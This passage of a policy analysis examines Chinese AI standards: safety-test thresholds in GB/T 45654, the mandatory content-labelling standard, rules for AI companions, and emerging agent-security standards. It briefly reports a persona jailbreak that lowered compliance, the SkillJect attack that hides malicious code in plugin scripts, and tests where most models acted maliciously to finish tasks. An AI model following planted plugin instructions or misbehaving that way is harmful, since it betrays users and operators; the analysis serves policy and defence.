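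Not every change relaxed the requirements. The May draft moved the 90% pass rate into an appendix "for reference", but the final text moved it back into the requirements. The final text also calls for more checking of training data. TC260-003 required a manual sample of 4,000 items from all the data combined, while the final appendix specifies 4,000 from each type, so a company training on text, images and video would check at least 12,000. Most of the added length is in this appendix, which sets out evaluation methods and expected results for each requirement.

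### The tests in the final text

The thresholds themselves hardly changed between February 2024 and April 2025:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of unspecified size | Exclude the source if over 5% of content is illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% pass |
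| Training data, with keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% pass |
| The model's answers, by hand and again with technical tools | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Model refuses at most 5% |

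"Illegal and unhealthy information" is a term from China's internet content rules. Here it mainly means content that poses any of the first 29 listed risks. The other two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical advice.

Only the 5% rule for data sources and the 90% rule for answers appear in the standard's main text. The other thresholds and all the sample sizes are in the reference appendix. A company could in principle meet the formal requirements while testing differently, but it would then have to persuade whoever reviewed its assessment.

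The standard tests refusals with both questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer, because a model could pass the test of its answers by refusing everything. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The standard is therefore meant to produce a model that discusses Chinese politics acceptably, which is harder to build than one that avoids the subject.

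A model that falls just short of the standard would sometimes pass these tests. Suppose a company samples exactly 1,000 answers, so that 900 must pass, and 89% of the model's answers are in fact acceptable. The expected number of passes is 890, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 9.9. The model therefore passes if its sample is at least about one standard deviation better than average, which happens about 17% of the time. A model whose true rate is 88% passes only about 3% of the time, while one at 91% fails about 12% of the time.

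Google's Gemma 2 27B appears to be one such borderline model. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had a compliance rate of 89.0% on the paper's own set of questions. The calculation also covers only one sample. If the company drew separate samples for the manual and technical checks, and both judged every answer correctly, an 89% model would have about a 3% chance of passing both. Repeated attempts would raise that chance again, and the standard sets no limit on them.

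Errors in judging the answers probably matter more than chance variation in the sample. When Cui and colleagues compared a single AI judge with a panel of legal experts, the judge caught 59% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the acceptable answers. If a model's true pass rate were 89%, a judge with those error rates would report about 91.5%, and the model would pass the test nearly every time. Three AI judges voting together, after correction by experts, caught over 95% of violations. The standard lets the company choose its tools.

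The appendix specifies that the question bank should have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning core socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, leaving 870 of the minimum 2,000 for the company to distribute as it likes. Since the 90% threshold applies to the total, a model could fail every question on four risks with 50 questions each and still pass, provided it answered everything else acceptably. Those four could include the promotion of terrorism and the promotion of violence. An official who saw the detailed results might well object in such an extreme case, even though the model had met the threshold.

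### How a recommended standard comes to bind

GB/T 45654 uses "shall" throughout. In a recommended standard, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim conformity, but any duty to conform must come from outside the standard. That duty can arise in several ways, some of which matter much more for AI than others.

The most important way recommended standards gain force is through their use in official reviews. SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security* explains that providers going through algorithm filing must assess themselves against the basic requirements and submit the report to the regulator. The requirements therefore supply a method for the security assessment in Article 17 of the 2023 measures. TC260-003 already contained the same instruction, and the introduction to the final standard lists filing, registration and testing among the work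 it supports.

Providers may still have some room to depart from the text. TC260-003 let companies use different measures if they could prove the same safety effect, and report that they "partially" met the requirements if they failed some provisions. The final standard, GB/T 45654, has no equivalent passage. Much depends on the officials, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found the filing procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing". Scholars have disagreed about whether filing is only registration or effectively a licence. The more it works like a licence, the closer GB/T 45654 comes to being mandatory for services that must file.

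**Citation in rules.** A law or regulation can require people to follow a named standard, which then has the force of the rule that cites it. A citation that gives a year normally fixes one edition. If no year is given, the latest edition applies, so a standards committee could change a legal duty by revising its own text. The 2023 measures came too early to cite the safety standard, GB/T 45654. The 2025 labelling measures require providers to comply with *mandatory* national standards, so they do not make GB/T 45654, a recommended standard, binding. Official practice, rather than a citation, seems to have given it force.

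A government body or state-owned company can write a recommended standard into a tender, and suppliers must then meet it to win the contract. This could matter a great deal in China, where the state is a large customer. But CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover government use, do not specify how agencies should choose a model. An agency could ask for conformity with GB/T 45654, a completed filing, or neither.

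**Contracts.** Private customers can do the same, and a supplier that falls short would then be in breach of contract. Under the safety standard, a provider that buys training data must have a valid contract, and must not use the data if the seller cannot give commitments about its source, quality and safety, with supporting materials. Data sellers that never offer an AI service to the public may therefore have to make these commitments, even though the standard is addressed to their customers. A company that publicly declares that it follows GB/T 45654 also takes on the civil liability that the Standardization Law attaches to disclosed standards.

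**Reference by courts.** A court deciding whether a provider took reasonable care could treat a recommended standard as evidence of good practice, though the standard would not bind the judge. A claimant might point to a test in the standard that the provider skipped, and a provider might show in its defence that it ran every test in it. GB/T 45654 took effect only in November 2025, so for now this use of standards probably matters more as a possibility for company lawyers to consider than as a source of judgments.

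Outside these routes, the standard remains voluntary. Its introduction says it mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and its definition of generative AI services covers only those offered to the public. A company that builds a model for its own staff or for research would face few of these pressures unless a customer imposed them.

### The mandatory standard on labelling

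The labelling standard works alongside the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a regulation issued jointly by the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The measures determine who must label which content, while the standard specifies how to label it. Article 11 of the measures connects the two by requiring providers to follow mandatory national standards when they label content.

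The CAC released both texts on 14 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025), and the two share an effective date. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which also translates the standard, argues that this was a deliberate change of practice. Companies had complained that regulations were vague and lacked practical guidance, so regulators issued the detail at the same time, including a further guide on how providers should encode their labels.

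Labels come in two forms. Visible labels are for the people who see or hear the content, and the standard specifies them by medium:

| Medium | Form of the visible label | Position and size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words stating that AI generated or synthesised the content, or a superscript "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Image | The same kind of wording | Edge or corner; letters at least 5% of the image's shortest side |
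| Audio | A spoken notice, or a short-long-short-short rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | Wording on the opening frame | Edge or corner; letters at least 5% of the frame's shortest side; at least two seconds |
| Chat interface | Wording on continuous display | Next to the content, or elsewhere on the screen such as the top, bottom or background |

An image 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high needs lettering at least 54 pixels tall. The rhythm of the audio label is Morse code for "AI". These requirements are easy to check, unlike most requirements in the safety standard. Anyone could test a video label with a ruler and a stopwatch, and two inspectors would rarely disagree about the result.

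Metadata labels are for platforms and regulators. The provider writes a field called "AIGC" into the file's descriptive data, where an ordinary viewer will not notice it. The field gives the name or code of the company that generated the content and a unique number for the item. When a platform distributes the file, it adds its own name and number. Another entry records how certain it is that AI generated the content: 1 if it did, 2 if it may have, and 3 if someone suspects it did.

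These values correspond to platforms' duties under Article 6 of the measures. If a platform finds a metadata label identifying AI content, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no such label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, it must tell viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must warn viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and app stores must check the labelling materials of apps that offer generative AI.

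Visible labels are compulsory only where content might confuse or mislead the public, though the standard's broad list of typical cases includes chatbots, image generators and music. Article 9 also allows a provider to supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The provider must first explain the user's own duties in the service agreement, then keep logs for at least six months. The metadata label stays in place. Digital watermarks inside the content, which are harder to remove than metadata, are optional.

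Despite fragmented authority, four agencies with different interests jointly wrote one set of labelling measures, supported by one technical standard. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes that standard, GB 45438, as China's first mandatory national standard on AI (Qian, 2026). The CAC's Party office proposed and manages it, which may explain much of the consistency between the measures and the standard. Shared authority seems to be less of a problem when one body clearly leads. On enforcement, Qian found that the CAC concentrates on providers and platforms while the Ministry of Public Security concentrates on users who spread false information, but that it is unclear how they coordinate or refer cases to each other.

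### Measured compliance

Measurements exist for some of the content that the safety standard covers. Cui and colleagues put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models and judged the answers against TC260's basic requirements. Most of the questions came from a benchmark by Fudan University and CESI, both of which also helped draft the standard. Another 203 were new questions about the Chinese constitution. For ten of the models, they report these compliance rates:

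| Chinese models | Rate | Other models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude 4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma 2 27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi 34B | 73.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% |

Across the full set, five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the threshold. Their developers presumably did not train them to satisfy Chinese regulators, so a high score is weak evidence that the standard changed a model's behaviour. The gap between Chinese and other models was widest on the constitution and core socialist values and much narrower on commercial violations. Any effect the standard itself has had on models' output is therefore probably strongest on political content.

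Yi 34B came out before TC260-003 and scored low, which is consistent with the requirements having improved later Chinese models. But newer models also benefit from better safety training in general, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The three legal experts who checked a sample of answers reached an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If experts differ this much about what counts as a violation, a company's pass rate depends partly on whom it asks. Scores also fell in a jailbreak test, which uses wording designed to get round a model's safeguards. When the prompt demanded an answer from a dangerous persona, the average for Chinese models fell from 97.0% to 90.6%, and the average for the others fell from 88.6% to 61.4%. The standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but its method for measuring the 90%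 pass rate does not require prompts of this kind.

There is plenty of evidence that the labelling rules are enforced, but almost none on how widely they are followed. In April 2026, nearly eight months after the rules took effect, the CAC found that two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Maoxiang, and its Jimeng AI website had not properly implemented the labels, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026). ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so a lack of resources or legal advice is very unlikely to explain the failure.

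A national campaign against AI misuse followed. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals include false information, impersonation and content harmful to minors, with no separate figure for missing labels. The CAC also said that the main chatbots' compliance with the labelling rules had improved, but gave no measurements.

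The best independent account is Qian's, based on the first ten months. Providers generally label their output, though business interests affect how they do it. Jimeng AI (Dreamina in English) gives watermarked images to free users and unmarked ones to paying customers. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 has no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

The system works less well once content leaves the provider. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove the metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer tools that erase visible watermarks. Platforms then have to rely on detection software, which is unreliable. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real one. In early June 2026, Qian found many unlabelled videos on WeChat and Rednote that were clearly AI-generated.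 Artists and writers also complained that platforms had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

The standard sets no accuracy level for detection, so a platform could miss half of all unlabelled content without failing a numerical test. Good data is scarce outside China too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, found little systematic, independent evidence on how social media platforms apply AI labels.

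### Which standard constrains developers more?

For a company developing a large model for the Chinese public, the recommended standard is probably a greater constraint than the mandatory labelling standard. The recommended standard affects which data the company can collect, how it filters and annotates them, what it trains the model to refuse and how many staff monitor the service. A poor assessment could also delay a launch. The labelling standard mainly requires the company to add some text and a metadata field to the model's output. This can drive away customers who dislike watermarks, but it does not affect how the model works.

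The mandatory standard, however, reaches more companies and leaves them less room to argue for alternatives. A social media platform or app store with no model of its own has labelling duties under the measures but little reason to consult GB/T 45654. A provider that thinks lettering at 4% of an image's height is legible still has to use 5%, whereas under the safety standard a company can try to convince officials that a different test is just as good.

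So legal force is a poor guide to how much a standard demands. A regulator can make a recommended standard effective by using it as the basis for a review, and a mandatory standard can do little about a difficult problem such as detection. The low number of mandatory AI safety standards in China is therefore less alarming than it looks. But the safety standard gets its influence from the filing system, so unlike a mandatory standard, it would lose influence if the CAC changed its filing procedures or if more of the important models fell outside them.

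CSET (2025) doubts that companies take the detailed requirements seriously after they have filed, given the rush among Chinese companies to develop new models. Under the standard, companies should carry out a new safety assessment after every important model update and update their question banks monthly. A company releasing models every few weeks has an obvious reason to rush or skimp on both.

### Speed, discretion and late publication

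The history of GB/T 45654 only partly supports the usual argument for voluntary standards, that regulators can write and change them quickly. TC260 took less than five months to turn its public draft of TC260-003 into a finished document, and less than three more months to publish a draft standard without the clause on filed models. Industry objections had an effect within one spring, while changing a law might have taken years. Companies could also test the requirements in pilots, with help from a technical support group, before the text was final.

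The recommended national standard took about 22 months from the start of drafting to the published approval of its final text, and another six months to take effect. The mandatory labelling standard took effect two months earlier, and its companion measures went from public draft to entry into force in about a year. The technical document was the faster route for the recommended standard's requirements. Later converting it to a GB/T standard made the requirements more stable but lost some of that speed.

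A clearer advantage of recommended standards is that they are easier to revise. The final safety standard added requirements for models on phones and other devices, and dropped fixed suspension limits that would have been awkward for some services. A fixed number in a mandatory standard is harder to correct. If two seconds turns out to be too short for viewers to notice a video label, the SAC will have to revise the standard through the full procedure.

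The burden falls mainly on companies that are unsure what officials expect. Some of the uncertainty comes from the standard's wording, which requires providers to combine foreign and domestic training data "reasonably" and suspend users who enter illegal content "many times". More of it comes from the standard's status. One reviewer might treat the appendix as suggestions, while another might reject a filing because the company sampled 3,000 items instead of 4,000. Such differences are more likely because, as Qian notes, the CAC's provincial offices vary in how rigorous their assessments are. Companies with good contacts among officials can more easily find out what will pass.

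Discretion can help or harm safety. An official who is not tied to the 90% threshold can reject a model that passes overall but fails badly on one serious risk, but can also approve a weak model from a company that the local government wants to support. Mandatory status would reduce this discretion without removing it. Qian argues that regulators seem to tolerate some non-compliance with labelling rules and use occasional campaigns to keep it within limits.

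Late publication needlessly shortens the time companies have to prepare. The labelling standard was public two weeks after issue, within the 20-day limit for mandatory standards, but recommended standards have no such deadline. The committee uploaded one of them, GB/T 45654, to its website on 30 June 2025, 66 days after issue, when about a third of the preparation time had passed.

Its two companion standards, GB/T 45674 on data annotation and GB/T 45652 on training data, were even harder to find. The main standard refers companies to both for more detail. The SAC also issued them in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of either final text by 19 December. CSET calls these delays a step backward in transparency. Anyone outside the process had to work from drafts published in April 2024, without knowing what had changed.

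The delay affected some groups more than others. About 40 organisations helped draft GB/T 45654, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, and their staff presumably knew the likely content well before the upload. Small start-ups, foreign companies and outside researchers had no such advantage. With earlier access, the researchers could have looked for weaknesses in the tests before companies began to rely on them.

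## AI companions and AI agents: several bodies writing rules at once

In 2026, Chinese regulators were writing requirements for two new kinds of AI product, agents and companions. Companions imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC clearly leads the work on companions, while several ministries, institutes and industry groups have published their own texts on agents. If divided authority causes overlap, delay and gaps, these problems should be noticeably worse for agents.

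### The measures on companions

The CAC published its draft measures on human-like AI interaction services, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Five bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, lists them as the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR. The measures took effect on 15 July.

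China's new rules on humanlike AI interaction services bar providers from encouraging suicide or self-harm, coaxing private information out of users, or manipulating them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. Providers also must not please users excessively or foster dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists these prohibitions, along with rules on security assessment and algorithm filing.

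Many observers worried about the draft's scope. It covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out could mean companion apps alone or virtually all chatbots. The final version covers only services that provide *continuous* emotional interaction, and excludes tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) finds that other duties became lighter too. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final version calls for "necessary intervention measures" and for contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

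The rules on children became stricter. Providers must now get parental consent for users under 14 and have separate modes for different age groups, and they may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

As with the generative AI measures in 2023, the CAC drafted alone, other ministries joined for the final version, and the final text was easier on companies. But the protection of minors improved in the same months, so bargaining between ministries, if that is what happened, did not only weaken the requirements.

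### A standard at least nine months behind

The mandatory standard on companions is expected to be approved in April 2027, nine months after the measures took effect. If companies then get about six months to adapt, as they did with the labelling standard, the measures will have been in force for about 15 months before anyone has to follow the standard.

April may also be too early. The SAC has to approve the project first, and the companion standard is not in its list of 27 June or in the next batch, *2026年第七批强制性国家标准计划* (2026), dated 30 July, though the SAC could have approved it in another batch. If it had not done so by August, the drafters would have about eight months for the remaining steps, including a public consultation that normally takes two months.

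SESEC says the proposal has basic and enhanced levels of requirements for data security, content safety and risk management. Participants disagreed about how to prevent the risks in practice, how to deal with over-reliance on AI, and whether two levels were enough. They also debated child protection and how users could delete what a companion remembers about them.

Over-reliance is probably the hardest of these. Every technical requirement in a mandatory standard must be verifiable, but there is no accepted way to measure excessive pleasing. Ma Yufei (2026), in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接*, considers four candidate measures: time spent, exchanges per day, the share of emotional words, and the share of use at night. All four are indirect, so someone who practises English with a companion for two hours every evening would score high on at least two without being dependent on it.

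The December draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). An inspector can easily check these thresholds, but they measure how long people use a service and how many use it, not whether it harms them. Ma expects standards to fall back on requirements like these, such as usage reminders and night-time limits, because what the law prohibits is so hard to test.

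The drafters also have to decide who owes each duty. One company may train the underlying model, another adapt it, a third run the app and a fourth sell the device. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for leaving the position of these parties unclear, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also propose considering users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

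### What providers follow in the meantime

Providers still have to obey the measures. The only mandatory standard that applies specifically to their services is GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content. SESEC expected it to cover the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI, and thought further standards would be needed because the measures are too general to set detailed thresholds.

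The recommended safety standard, GB/T 45654, also applies to companions that run on generative models and go through filing. It overlaps with the measures in some areas, including content that promotes violence, but its main test is applied to one answer at a time. Emotional dependence builds up over weeks of individually harmless replies, so a companion could easily pass that test and still encourage the dependence that the measures prohibit.

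For the duties specific to companions, each provider has to judge for itself which messages indicate a crisis, what counts as a necessary intervention, and how much flattery is too much. Cautious companies may do more than the eventual standard requires, while others can argue, for now, that nobody has told them where the limit is.

Rules on related subjects have also multiplied. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, lists four initiatives within a few weeks in spring 2026: the CAC's companion measures, the ethics review measures, MIIT's plan for humanoid robot standards, and the CAC's draft measures on digital humans (AI-generated characters with a human appearance). The guide treats these as layers of one system, in which the CAC covers the conversation and the on-screen character, MIIT covers the physical machine, and ethics review applies underneath.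 This reading is reasonable, but a company selling a talking robot for elderly people might have to check its product against all four.

The mandatory standard for smart toys on the SAC's July list is an example of a more organised approach. It covers the network and data security of these toys, some of which are companions for children. The CAC is the responsible department, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security are formally named as co-responsible, and the drafters have 12 months.

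### Why the companion standard is late

The labelling measures and standard came out together, even though four agencies shared the work. The companion measures have five signatories, with the same lead agency and the same committee, but their standard is running at least nine months behind. The number of agencies can hardly explain the difference. A better explanation seems to be that emotional dependence is harder to specify than the size of a label.

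The rewriting after the scope changed also took time. Divided authority could have contributed to this delay if the NDRC or MIIT pressed for the narrower scope, but companies had an interest in it too, and the agencies have not published an account of their discussions.

Ma calls the existing standards fragmented because separate sets cover emotional computing, content labelling, data security and recommendation algorithms, and none brings them together for companions. TC260 is responsible for at least two of these subjects, labelling and data security, so a single committee can produce this kind of fragmentation. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of CESI, told Xinhua that the measures still needed supporting standards and better coordination between departments. He is probably well informed, since his institute houses TC260's secretariat, but his call for coordination is weak evidence of a specific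 problem because Chinese officials recommend it in almost any context.

### How agencies responded to OpenClaw

The three warnings about OpenClaw in February and March 2026 were part of a longer series of responses. The table follows the account in *AI Safety in China*, except for the last row.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) | 13 companies sign commitments on agent safety, before OpenClaw becomes a national concern |
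| 5 February | MIIT's National Vulnerability Database | Warning of "relatively high security risks" in some versions |
| Mid-March | CNCERT | Warning about hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins and misread user intentions |
| A week later | Ministry of State Security | Popular safety manual |
| By April | CNCERT | Separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers |
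| By April | TC260 | Draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, and on choosing a cloud service |
| By April | AIIA | Security tests of cloud platforms and a collection of good practice |
| Early May | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Joint policy on AI agents in general |

The early warnings came quickly because no body had to wait for the others. The ministry's manual drew more than a million views on the social network Rednote. A single regulator might have issued one combined notice, which users would have found more convenient, but that notice might not have appeared until CNCERT's warning did, five or six weeks after MIIT's.

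None of these responses created a new binding requirement, however. The warnings and guides were advice, and the AIIA's commitments were voluntary.

The May policy is the best sign of coordination. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says agents pose risks because they act autonomously and have extensive permissions on users' devices. The official mentions leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour, but also presents the policy as a way to carry out the "AI+" plan, which aims for over 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The three agencies were therefore coordinating to promote agents as much as to make them safe.

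TC260 worked on the technical side, publishing a 90-page research report in spring 2026. The report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats with countermeasures. According to AI Safety in China, it mainly covers operational problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. But it includes limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in the system, which would also matter if an agent escaped its operator's control. TC260 proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The first is a general security framework, and others cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among agents, and classifying applications by their security needs.

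### The mandatory standard on agents

By early April, the CAC had also proposed a mandatory standard on the security of agent applications. That was less than two months after MIIT's first warning, though the CAC may have started preparing the standard before OpenClaw became popular. It is project 20263116-Q-252 in the SAC's June plan, and the press reported it in July.

SESEC lists what the standard would cover:

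- identification of the agent
- permissions on the user's device, and the use of tools
- collection and use of data
- human intervention in high-risk operations
- protection of inputs and outputs
- logs and continuous monitoring
- blocking of abnormal behaviour, and emergency shutdown

The planned mandatory national standard on agent security would apply to agents on phones, computers and wearable devices and in the cloud, provided they can use system or local tools to do what a user wants. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have duties under it. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) adds that the standard focuses on products and services for the public and should give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. It may therefore not cover an agent that a company builds for its own staff.

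China Mobile, a state-owned operator, leads the drafting. According to Xinhua, it is building on earlier work in TC260, MIIT's AI standardisation committee, the telecoms standards association and the International Telecommunication Union. It therefore already knows the committees most likely to produce competing texts. In July 2026, four of its employees submitted a draft, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet protocols. The draft proposes 55 measures under four headings, to be assessed partly through simulated attacks. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it has no official standing, but it may indicate how China Mobile would like to check compliance with the Chinese requirements.

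As of early December 2026, the drafters do not appear to have published a text for comment. Their 18-month drafting period ends in late December 2027, and the SAC must then approve the result and allow a transition period, so the standard is unlikely to take effect before 2028, after the target date for 70% adoption. Most of this time goes to drafting within one committee. The stages that involve other bodies, from the CAC's proposal to the SAC's initial approval, took about three months.

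### Is it too early for a mandatory standard?

Some participants in TC260's meetings objected to making the standard mandatory. According to SESEC, they argued that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules could hold back innovation if they come too soon.

The May policy from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT defines an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution (quoted in Zhao Jingwu 2026, *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*). This definition helps with policy but is not precise enough for a product inspector. A program that can delete files on a user's laptop but forgets everything between tasks might not count, because it arguably lacks memory. The standard's planned scope would include it, because that scope depends on whether a system can use tools to act. That seems the better test for safety,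 since the program's ability to act makes it dangerous.

Zhao accepts that the technology, the business models and the division of labour in the industry have not settled. Detailed rules about one protocol or design could be out of date before they take effect, but most of the planned requirements are much less specific. Keeping logs, limiting permissions, asking a person before a risky step and providing an off switch are established ideas in computer security and would make sense for almost any kind of agent.

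The risks are already present. CAICT's first published results for 2026, on agents that run on users' devices, showed little harmful content, but many systems did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Researchers at a Beijing university and China Mobile tested ten leading models in dilemmas where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time, according to AI Safety in China.

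The objection is stronger for verification. The same newsletter describes SkillJect, an attack on coding agents that hides malicious code in a plugin's helper scripts and puts innocent-looking instructions in its documentation. It succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a simple injected instruction. An agent could pass a test of resistance to malicious plugins that used only the simple attack and still be vulnerable to SkillJect. A mandatory standard that lists the attacks to test will soon be out of date, but if testers choose the attacks themselves, two laboratories may reach different results. The drafters could put the general duty in the mandatory standard and list the attacks in a recommended standard that TC260 updates more often.

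### Agent standards side by side

The mandatory standard will join several other standards and drafts on AI agents. Besides the plans already described, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that SAMR released seven standards on connections between agents on 26 June, the day before the SAC approved the mandatory project. *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (DoNews, 2026) reports that MIIT consulted on plans for sector standards on agent interfaces and on the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (MLex) covers a further draft from the cybersecurity standard-setters, presumably TC260.

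| Body | Text | Legal force | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC, through TC260 | Basic security requirements for agent applications | Mandatory national standard | Security of agents for the public, from design to maintenance | Approved as a project on 27 June 2026; drafting |
| SAMR | Seven standards on agent interconnection | National standards, apparently recommended | How agents identify and find one another, cooperate and call tools | Released 26 June 2026 |
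| TC260's data security group (WG8) | Data processing security requirements for agents | National standard, apparently recommended | Data that agents collect, store, share and delete | Proposed in spring 2026 |
| TC260 (presumably) | Safety requirements for agents' interaction | Guide, apparently a technical document | Contact with other agents and outside tools | Draft published July 2026 |
| TC260 | Practice guide for OpenClaw | Technical document | Safe installation, use and removal | Draft published by April 2026 |
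| MIIT | MCP application security requirements | Sector standard | Security of connections that use MCP | Project plan out for comment by October 2026 |
| MIIT | Classification and basic requirements for agent interfaces | Sector standard | Types of interface | Project plan out for comment by October 2026 |
| China Software Industry Association | T/SIA 065-2025 | Association standard | Security of agents' actions | In force since October 2025 |
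| Internet Society of China | T/ISC 0094-2025 | Association standard | Abilities agents need in different applications | In force since January 2026 |
| Xinhuanet and CAICT | Guide to grading assistant agents | None | Five levels of security | Published June 2026 |

AI Safety in China reported in April that drafting of the MCP standard was under way, but MIIT was still consulting on the project in the autumn. Experts may have begun drafting before MIIT formally approved the work, or there may be more than one text.

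The associations' voluntary standards came first, but few companies had to follow them. The software association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025) took effect four months before MIIT's warning about OpenClaw, and the Internet Society's *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求* (2025) includes its own definition of "agent".

### Duplication, conflict and complementarity

Most of the planned mandatory requirements have a counterpart elsewhere:

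| Topic in the mandatory standard | Other texts on the same topic | Likely relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent | Interconnection standards | Complementary, if both use the same identity codes |
| Use of tools | Interconnection standards, MCP standard, TC260's July draft, Xinhuanet guide | Duplication; conflict possible |
| Collection and use of data | WG8 proposal | Partly duplicate, with much more detail in the proposal |
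| Human approval of risky steps | WG8 proposal, Xinhuanet guide | Duplication; the steps that need approval may differ |
| Logs | WG8 proposal, Xinhuanet guide | Conflict possible with rules on deletion |

Dividing the subjects makes sense in several places. The interconnection standards give agents what Cao calls an identity system, so that one company's agent can recognise another's. The mandatory standard can then specify what an identified agent may do. Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*, also presents the seven standards as a common framework for connection, so security is only part of their purpose.

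Tool use is the clearest case of duplication, because at least five texts cover how an agent calls tools. SAMR released one, the CAC is responsible for another, and MIIT is planning a third. A developer using MCP might have to check its design against all three of these. Whether they conflict depends on details that the public descriptions leave out, such as how an agent proves that it has permission to use a tool. No drafts of the MCP and mandatory texts are available, so nobody outside the process can judge yet.

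MIIT's plan also tests the SAMR measures that discourage sector standards on cross-industry subjects, since banks and hospitals can use MCP as easily as telecoms companies can. MIIT could reply that it is regulating its own industries, software and communications services. If the SAC accepts the MCP standard without objection, the measures will look weaker than their wording suggests.

Two working groups within TC260 may set conflicting rules on logs. The mandatory standard would require companies to keep records of what an agent did. The WG8 proposal sets requirements for deleting data and applies them to summaries and other data derived from the original. If a user deletes a medical document that an agent has read, the log may still contain a summary of it, and the company would need to know which requirement takes precedence. The two working groups can settle this fairly easily if they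 compare drafts, for example by requiring logs that record the action without the content.

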